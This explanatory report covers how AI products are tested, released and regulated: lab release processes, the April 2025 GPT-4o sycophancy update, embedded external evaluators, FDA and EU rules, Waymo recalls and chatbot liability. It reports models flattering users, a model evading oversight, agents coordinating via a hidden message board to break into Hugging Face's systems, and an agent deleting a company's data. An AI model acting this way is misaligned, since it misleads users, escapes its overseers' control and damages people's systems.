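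2. Hands-on use. Experienced staff spend a long time talking to the model to judge how it behaves. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".
3. Safety tests. These mostly cover harm that a malicious user could do with the model. Staff also check its answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
4. Red teaming. For the most capable models and for risky new products, people inside and outside the company attack the model on purpose to find weaknesses.
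5. A trial on users, or A/B test. A small share of users gets the new version, and the company looks at their ratings, their preferences and how much they use it.
6. The decision, followed by release and monitoring.

For a major release, the company also publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, known faults and safeguards.

Developers base much of their case for release on comparisons with earlier models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model handled difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless ones. Some of these requests came from real use and others from human testers trying to break the model. In July, Anthropic made a similar comparison in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, reporting that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale and which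 the company had judged to pose very little risk of acting against its developer's intentions.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor is a sensible test if the new one will replace the old one, but it doesn't set a minimum standard. A model can invent fewer citations than its predecessor and still invent far too many. The accepted level of risk can also rise over time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low rather than very low, and the company released both models.

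A company's own leaders decide whether a product is ready. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal safety group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he appoints decides. A board committee can review the decision. Some governments also test models before release, but the outside experts a laboratory invites have no veto.

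Customers can read the system card to judge for themselves whether a model is ready, though this can be difficult. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune that the card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't always explain properly how OpenAI ran its tests. The scores in the launch announcement were also the highest the model reached at any effort setting, so a customer who uses a cheaper setting may get worse results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) correctly warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", but OpenAI added this warning six days after the launch, when it was less useful.

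### What the safety frameworks limit

Most leading laboratories publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. OpenAI's has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", and Astra was the company's first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that such a model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown weaknesses in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can still release a model that reaches a threshold, but it must have strong enough safeguards in place, and it released Astra with safeguards.

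None of the main frameworks sets a maximum rate for ordinary errors. METR compared the laboratories' policies in December 2025 and described them as commitments on severe risks. A model could invent a court case in one of every ten answers without coming near any of the frameworks' thresholds. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

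The closest thing to an exception is xAI, which makes Grok. In the August 2025 version of its Risk Management Framework, the company promised to keep its models' dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. This test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives when asked neutrally, so it measures lying rather than honest mistakes. The limit is also weak, because a model could lie in almost half the cases and still meet it.

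Developers have reason to set separate error limits for different uses rather than a single limit. Some uses can tolerate far more errors than others, and error rates depend so much on the questions that a company could meet almost any limit by choosing easy ones. Separate limits are quite feasible for narrow products. The maker of a legal research tool, for example, could promise that every case the tool cites exists, since software can check that. The laboratories have already set thresholds for catastrophic abilities, which are also hard to measure.

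### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a release process is an update that made GPT-4o more prone to flattery. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. The next update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

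The update passed its automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests the company used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy by name.

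OpenAI therefore had to choose between trusting good numbers and acting on a few people's unease. It trusted the numbers, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and has since said that this was "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

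A larger trial probably wouldn't have helped OpenAI. The A/B test measured whether people liked the new replies, and sycophancy is a fault that people like, at least for a few days. More users would only have made that measurement more precise. The testers' unease was the best warning the company had, but it was vague and came without a score.

The withdrawal was fast because ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't take back the copies that other people have downloaded.

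OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on use.
- Before some releases, users could volunteer for an early "alpha" phase.
- It would announce even small updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.

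The promise on hallucination didn't include a number, and an error rate can still rise from one model to the next. Aigazine, an AI news site, reported figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2. In tests meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the share of claims that were wrong rose from 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking to 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, then fell to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of replies with at least one major error rose from 7.3% to 8.8%, then fell to 5.8%.

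OpenAI released GPT-5.1 about six months after making its promise. This suggests that a moderate rise in ordinary errors isn't enough to stop a launch, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The company may have judged the model better overall, and it may not have had these exact figures at the time. The figures also rely on an AI model's grading of the answers.

### Selling a product with known faults

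A company that knows about a fault can fix it, delay the release, or release the product anyway and try to limit the damage. The easiest way to do that is to add a label. Apple called its news summaries "beta", and ChatGPT has a warning under its text box that it can make mistakes.

There is little direct evidence that the warning under a chatbot's text box changes what people do. Research on other warnings suggests that a lot depends on the design. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown to real users by web browsers. People ignored 70% of Chrome's warnings about untrusted connections but only 33% of Firefox's. They ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software in either browser. But these warnings interrupted the user, appeared only when something was suspicious, and named the danger. The chatbot warning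 does none of this. It is the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so it can't help anyone decide which answers to check.

More specific warnings have worked better in AI products too. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on answers that expressed doubt in the first person. But warning about some answers may make the rest look safer than they are. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that when some false news headlines carried a warning, people rated the false headlines without one as more accurate.

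A staged release limits harm more directly than a notice, because it doesn't depend on anybody reading it. The company gives the product to a small group first and widens access as evidence comes in. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra went first to customers in a programme called Daybreak and then to a select group, before broad release. Anthropic also gave some customers early access to Fable 5 before its June 2026 launch and printed their feedback in its announcement. A company is unlikely to choose feedback that dwells on a product's faults for its own launch.

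If a fault turns up once in 100,000 conversations, it will appear about ten times a day when the first group of users has a million conversations a day, and 10,000 times a day at a billion. Ten cases are enough for the company to find the problem, provided somebody recognises it. A deleted folder is easy to recognise, but a user's delusion that builds up over months is not, and few companies would hold a product back for that long. The first users may also be unlike later ones, and a group of software engineers won't reveal much about how a model talks to lonely teenagers.

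Anthropic also sells one model in two forms. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos lacks some of these safeguards and goes to approved organisations. When the first pair came out, *Behold Mythos!* reported that Mythos 5 would initially go to selected partners, and that Anthropic warned that Fable's safeguards were imperfect and could interfere with legitimate work.

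This arrangement addresses misuse but does little about malfunctions. Both forms use the same underlying model, so Fable is presumably about as likely as Mythos to misread a request or invent a reference. Anthropic used the same reasoning to infer that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5. Somebody who chooses Fable because it is the version "with safeguards" is still exposed to the model's mistakes.

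### The argument over early release

The most practical argument for releasing early, which OpenAI makes, is that some faults appear only in use. After the GPT-4o update, it concluded that its tests would never catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtle problems, such as a change of tone. The arithmetic supports this, because a limited number of tests is likely to miss a rare fault. But a company can learn from use without exposing everybody at once, as OpenAI itself planned to do with an alpha phase. A company also learns only about faults that somebody notices and reports. Users spotted the update's flattery within days, whereas the harm from long delusional conversations came to light mainly through support groups, the press and lawsuits.

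Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued more broadly in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that a gradual introduction gives people, institutions and governments time to understand what is happening and to adapt. Courts seem to be adapting to invented citations, with sanctions, databases and automatic checks, but this has taken more than three years and over 2,300 recorded cases, and the models kept changing in the meantime. Adaptation is easier when changes come slowly, but a company can follow the argument for early release without slowing down.

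The remaining argument is that waiting does harm. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Groves, compared allowing driverless cars on the road when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The earlier release saved more lives in nearly all of the study's scenarios, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands. This argument is strong for a product with a measured benefit, such as Waymo's lower injury rate, but much weaker for a headline summariser, because readers would lose very little from a year's delay.

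Critics object that early release turns customers, often paying ones, into test subjects. OpenAI disclosed at launch that Astra sometimes tries to evade oversight. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* credited the company for saying so openly, but added that it was "shipping a behaviour it has not solved, to paying customers". Disclosure partly answers this objection, since a business that reads the system card can decide not to buy, but most people who use ChatGPT will never read one.

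They also have little say over later changes. The thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* on OpenAI's user forum includes a request to see what an update changes before it arrives, and perhaps to defer or decline it. A reply accused somebody in the thread of using a bot to pose as a real user, but the request is reasonable whoever wrote it. Phone owners can often do this, but ChatGPT's users can't because OpenAI changes the model on its own servers. Letting people stay on the old version for a few weeks would have protected some of them from the flattery, though it would also delay repairs.

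Another objection is that competition, not evidence, sets the launch date. Constellation Research described Astra's launch as part of OpenAI's effort to recover after falling behind its rivals' pace of releases. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to "pace the frontier", which suggests he did not think each company was already free to take as long as it liked. A company that delays alone may lose customers to a rival with a less careful product, and then the public gains nothing. This is an argument for common rules more than a defence of any particular launch.

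The objection about consent is the hardest to answer. A person who installs a coding agent has accepted some risk, but the people waiting for rental cars that PocketOS's customers could no longer find had not, and neither had the students whose names Glendale's system skipped. A label or an alpha phase gives such people no warning, because they never see the product. Early release is therefore easiest to defend when the user chose the product, can see its mistakes and can undo them, and when those mistakes harm nobody else.

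### Who checks the laboratories?

Until recently, outside experts usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, coordinating through a hidden message board, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss faults in a company's procedures, like a monitor that doesn't cover every agent.

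In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic began in October with six people from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organisations, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

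| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models, and how much AI is speeding up its research | Six people |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of its monitoring is planned | Sets its own priorities within that run |
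| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publishes some findings |

OpenAI's programme is narrower than the access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz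 (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge.

### What the assessors may publish

Anthropic and OpenAI worry that outside evaluators will reveal trade secrets. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a report that both companies wanted strict control over publication until at least October 5. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its work, because evaluators it already knows choose their own methods and decide what to publish. With new firms, it keeps the right to approve reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it doesn't want to approve whole reports and usually just removes secret details.

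Under the final terms, METR can publish what it finds at Anthropic, and the company can't veto it. Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories, but it also decides what falls into them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency".

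The first major report under Anthropic's new arrangement shows how much this right matters. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know METR's conclusions and that much of the supporting evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

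Liam Byrne, who chairs a committee of the British Parliament, wrote to Anthropic about the removed material on November 27. On December 4, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply it, saying it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by December 11, writing that the refusal added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. This request is hard to refuse on the grounds White gave, because a confidential copy would not have to reach any competitor.

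Some critics doubt that METR is the right organisation to do this. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement but defines it financially and operationally, for example as not holding shares in the company.

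METR's record partly answers these objections. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* publicly concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research. One wouldn't expect that from a captive reviewer. The objection about authority still stands, because METR couldn't make Anthropic do anything about its findings. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

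For ordinary mistakes, what assessors are asked to test matters more than whether they are independent. The METR review covered Claude Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's data, but it examined whether the model could automate research, not how often it would delete the wrong thing. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, points out that an evaluator who tests only a model can miss the effect of the software around it, and that testing a complete agent is still expensive. At PocketOS, that software included a token with far too many permissions and a delete command that required no confirmation, and nobody at either laboratory is assigned to look for such flaws.

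## How do regulators and courts decide what may be sold?

In the United States, a company can sell a general chatbot as soon as its own managers think it is ready, but a company that makes software for spotting strokes on brain scans has to show evidence to a regulator before selling it. The rules differ because they depend mostly on what a product is for, and hardly at all on how its software works.

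Governments and courts control AI errors in four main ways:

| Method | Who must show what | When | What error is tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (US medical devices, Californian robotaxis, Chinese chatbots) | The maker shows the regulator that the product is safe enough, or as good as an accepted one | Before sale, and again for major changes | Usually a judgement of benefit against risk; China sets percentages |
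| Self-certification and recall (US cars) | The maker certifies that the car meets the standards; a regulator who wants to force a recall has to show a defect | Certification before sale, recall after | Any fault that doesn't pose an unreasonable safety risk |
| Self-assessment against legal duties (high-risk AI in the EU) | The maker documents its tests, accuracy and human oversight, and usually checks them itself | Before sale, with inspections possible later | An "appropriate" level, which the maker declares |
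| Liability (everywhere) | The injured person usually shows that the product or the company's conduct caused the harm | After the harm | Whatever a court doesn't find negligent or defective, and everything nobody sues over |

A product can come under several of these at once. A Waymo car in San Francisco needs a permit and is also subject to recalls and lawsuits.

### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, has two main routes for bringing devices to market. Most AI devices take the easier one, known as 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make the device less safe or effective. This rarely requires a new clinical trial.

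Small declines can add up when each new device is compared only with the one before it, just as they can when a laboratory compares a new model only with its last one. Suppose the FDA accepted each new device as equivalent even if its tumour detection rate was two percentage points lower than its predecessor's. After five generations, the rate could be ten points lower than the original device's. Reviewers would probably notice a decline that large, but the rule requires only a comparison with the previous device, not a minimum detection rate.

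The harder route, premarket approval, is for the riskiest devices. The maker has to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, normally with clinical trials. Even here there is no fixed limit on errors, because the FDA weighs probable benefit against probable harm. A cancer detector that misses some tumours can still pass if it finds enough that doctors would have missed. (A third route covers new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.)

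Under either route, retraining a system requires a new application if the change could significantly affect safety. To make such updates easier, Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022. In a plan, the maker describes what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what result would count as a pass. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

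Such a plan works only for changes the maker can foresee. When a device is built on another company's model, that company's updates may change how the device behaves, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) points out in its summary of the FDA's latest thinking. The company might not tell the device maker about the updates.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. The agency suggests rating the risk of each function on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting without a person, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The FDA also suggests testing these devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, first with benchmarks and then with confirmation in clinical use.

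Regulators are borrowing from medical schools because testing every input is a problem. The FDA says the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", as quoted by the regulatory affairs society RAPS. It therefore asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for close monitoring afterwards.

None of this is policy yet. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from another law firm, warns that formal rules could be months or years away. The key guidance took several years to follow a similar 2019 paper on AI devices. The FDA's new paper also doesn't settle which generative AI functions count as devices, or how much evidence each level of risk would require. It does say that the device maker has to evaluate the finished device, even if somebody else built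 the model. Model developers could voluntarily file information with the FDA for device makers to cite.

The FDA received hundreds of comments on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to answer for these devices because developers are best placed to evaluate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools. It also wants clinician oversight to be central to the rules. The evidence on automation bias is a reason for caution about relying on that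 oversight, since even very experienced radiologists made far more mistakes when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

While it consults on generative AI, the FDA has relaxed its oversight of other software. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that some programs that advise professionals are not legally devices if they meet certain conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. Under guidance from January 2026, the FDA will no longer enforce device rules against a wider range of advisory software, including some programs that recommend a single option, such as one particular antibiotic. The National Law Review notes that the guidance doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether that option was the only clinically appropriate one. According to Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated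 FDA guidance*, the change may also create an opportunity for language models in radiology.

Under a pilot programme called TEMPO, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its pre-sale authorisation requirement for selected devices that help Medicare patients with chronic diseases. ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* stresses that this leniency is temporary, depends on active monitoring and can be withdrawn if safety concerns arise. But the FDA has not defined in advance how much evidence a company needs to join the pilot.

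### Cars

American carmakers can sell a car without prior approval if they certify that it meets federal safety standards. These standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags but don't include a driving test for software. If the maker or NHTSA, the road safety regulator, later finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, the maker has to recall the cars and fix them at its own expense. This system was developed around mechanical parts, and when Waymo's software let cars drive into standing water, NHTSA (2026) listed the affected component under "electrical system".

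California also requires permits for driverless cars. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the rules the department adopted in April. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to carry the public. Each test phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for a car and 500,000 for a heavy truck. It must submit a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Robotaxi companies must also meet the requirements of the state's Public Utilities Commission (Covington, 2026).

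Meeting the mileage requirement is very weak evidence of safety by itself. With no injury crashes in 50,000 miles, a company could be 95% confident only that its rate was below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. The DMV therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case and on its own powers after it issues a permit. It can limit a fleet's size or speed, or restrict where and in what weather it operates. Local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct them to leave within two minutes. A similar rule in Texas might have helped the ambulance crews in Austin.

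China also requires permits, even for some cars with a driver at the wheel. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved the first two models that can drive themselves while the driver looks away, one from Changan and one from a BAIC brand. The approvals covered only certain roads, at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and 80 km/h in Beijing. Earlier that year, the ministry had told carmakers to stop testing unfinished driving software on their customers and to get approval before sending out major changes to automated driving functions.

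### One fault, two recalls

Waymo's construction-zone fault shows how a recall works when the defect is in software. The dates up to June come from the company's filing with NHTSA:

1. On May 19, 2026, the day after seven cars had driven into closed lanes in the Bay Area, a Waymo safety committee restricted freeway driving.
2. On June 8 its safety board decided on a recall.
3. Between June 16 and June 29 Waymo sent new software to all 3,871 affected cars. The software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow down if the car might be in one.
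4. Between October 1 and November 9, Waymo cars were involved in 11 more closed-lane incidents.
5. On November 11 California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every other market too.
6. On November 19 Waymo filed a second recall for the problem, covering 4,488 cars.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the October and November figures and describes the recall as apparently covering the whole fleet. Nobody was hurt in the 11 incidents. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix in late November, and for now the remedy is to keep its cars off freeways.

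Two weeks is very fast for a recall. Owners of ordinary cars have to bring them to a workshop, and many never do. But the process only ensures that every car receives the fix. Waymo wrote the software, tested it and decided when freeway trips could resume, and federal law didn't require anyone outside the company to check beforehand that the fix worked.

The same thing may have happened with school buses. Waymo sent out a fix between November 5 and November 17, 2025, before it had decided on a recall. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had failed, because most of the violations had come after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). That doesn't quite prove the software hadn't improved. Waymo's fleet has grown, so its cars meet more buses, and violations per bus could have fallen while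 the total rose.

Some fixes seem to go smoothly. On the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo filed another after a collision at an intersection. A car had followed an officer's directions, but then something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the fleet by November 6, almost two weeks before filing the recall.

California's permit let the state ban Waymo's cars from freeways without first proving a defect, a power federal regulators lacked. On November 5, three Waymos entered a closure on Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the ban took effect on November 11. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) explains that Waymo now has to prove that its cars reliably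 detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to reconcile with a second recall for much the same problem. But the DMV has not published the failure rate it would accept as "reliably". If that rate were fewer than one failure per thousand closures, Waymo would need to handle about 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake to show this, and most of those would have to be simulated or staged.

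### High-risk products in the European Union

The EU's AI Act takes in many kinds of product at once. Its strictest rules for products that remain legal apply to "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring loan applicants, marking exams and identifying faces, and to AI that serves as a safety component in products like lifts and medical devices. Before selling such a system, the maker has to:

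- assess the foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge that what remains is acceptable;
- test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance;
- achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions;
- design the system so that people can oversee it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias.

Two people generally have to confirm a remote face recognition match before anyone acts on it, though governments can drop this requirement for police work. The research on paired reviewers suggests that both people may make the same mistake when the faces look alike.

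The Act sets no numerical error rate because no single number would suit all of these products. A face matcher that wrongly flags one person in a thousand would be a nuisance at a quiet office door but would cause dozens of false alarms a day at a large airport. A hiring tool can reject good candidates or accept bad ones, and someone has to decide which error matters more. Measured accuracy also depends heavily on which test cases the maker picks.

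Lawmakers left the details to technical standards, and the committees writing them fell behind schedule. Until the standards are ready, "appropriate" means whatever a maker can justify to an inspector. For most of the listed uses, the maker does the assessment without any outside body. Companies still have a reason to take the assessment seriously, because breaking the rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

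The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products. So no one selling a high-risk system in Europe has to meet the Act's accuracy requirement yet. Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. These cover documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, severe risks, but they don't limit how often a chatbot may invent a fact.

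### China's registered chatbots

China sets numerical pass marks for chatbots. A company that offers one to the public there generally has to pass a security assessment and register the service with the internet regulator, and more than 600 services had done so by late 2025. Under the technical standard behind the assessment, the company draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger bank and shows that at least 90% of the chatbot's answers are acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

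The limit on needless refusals is sensible, since a chatbot that refused everything would otherwise pass. But the 90% figure doesn't measure factual accuracy. Much of the standard concerns political content, discrimination and other prohibited material, and inaccuracy is a smaller part of the list, so a chatbot could recognize every forbidden topic and still invent court cases.

### Is the United States licensing frontier models?

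American policy on the most advanced models doesn't fit neatly into any of the four methods. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what can go to foreign countries and nationals, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on July 1. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

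Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. That seems mostly right, because a company that knows the government can take its product off the market will want the government's agreement before launch, whatever the order calls the arrangement. The main counterargument is that no law requires a licence, and a company can ignore the framework without breaking any rule.

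The framework lacks the part of a licensing system that would help outsiders. The FDA publishes what an applicant has to show, and a company it turns down can appeal. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what a model has to pass. Export controls are also a national security tool, so they presumably wouldn't block a model that gave voters wrong deadlines but was of no use to a foreign army.

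### Paying for a chatbot's mistake

For most chatbots and agents, the main legal control on ordinary errors is the risk of a lawsuit. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel.

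Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a customer had no reason to trust one page over another. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but they could easily adopt its reasoning that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers.

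Companies that supply general chatbots have fared better in court. Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false report that he had been accused of embezzlement. He lost in May 2025. The judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong and to the fact that the journalist had not believed the claim. In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a suit over false information about a university, although the chatbot had offered the user 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court held that the offer didn't bind the company and that the user had to show the company was at fault.

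A warning label can protect a company well in court even though there is little evidence that it changes how users behave. This gives companies a legal reason to keep the label whether or not anybody reads it.

People suing over deaths and injuries argue instead that the chatbot is a defective product. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies allowed product claims about the app's design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not about the ideas in its messages. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The case settled before a jury could consider either point. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies causing his death and argues that he had broken its terms of use. Seven more suits followed in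 November 2025, and eight states sued in October 2026. No court has yet held a chatbot company liable for an injury. Causation is the hardest part to prove because many of the users were already in distress.

Carmakers have less protection. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot was in a fatal crash while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla had told drivers to watch the road, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami still found the company one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment.

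### Europe's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether people install it or use it online. Someone who is injured has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless.

A defect in a neural network is difficult to prove because nobody can point to a faulty line of code. The directive therefore lets courts order a company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses. Courts can also presume a defect if one is likely but the case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove. A maker can be liable for faults that its updates introduce and for failing to supply a safety update. In many countries it can still argue that nobody could have discovered the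 defect with the knowledge of the time, but that argument would be implausible for hallucination, which developers describe in their own system cards.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss. A European in Moffatt's position would therefore need another kind of claim. So would a company like PocketOS, because the directive excludes data used for work. A person whose agent deleted 15 years of family photographs would have a better case. The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product, which leaves its application to chatbots unsettled. A company could argue that a wrong drug dose is bad information, like a misprint in a book. A claimant would reply that the defect is in the software that produced it. National courts will have to decide, and the Commission has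 withdrawn a companion proposal on AI and fault that might have helped.

### How much does liability change?

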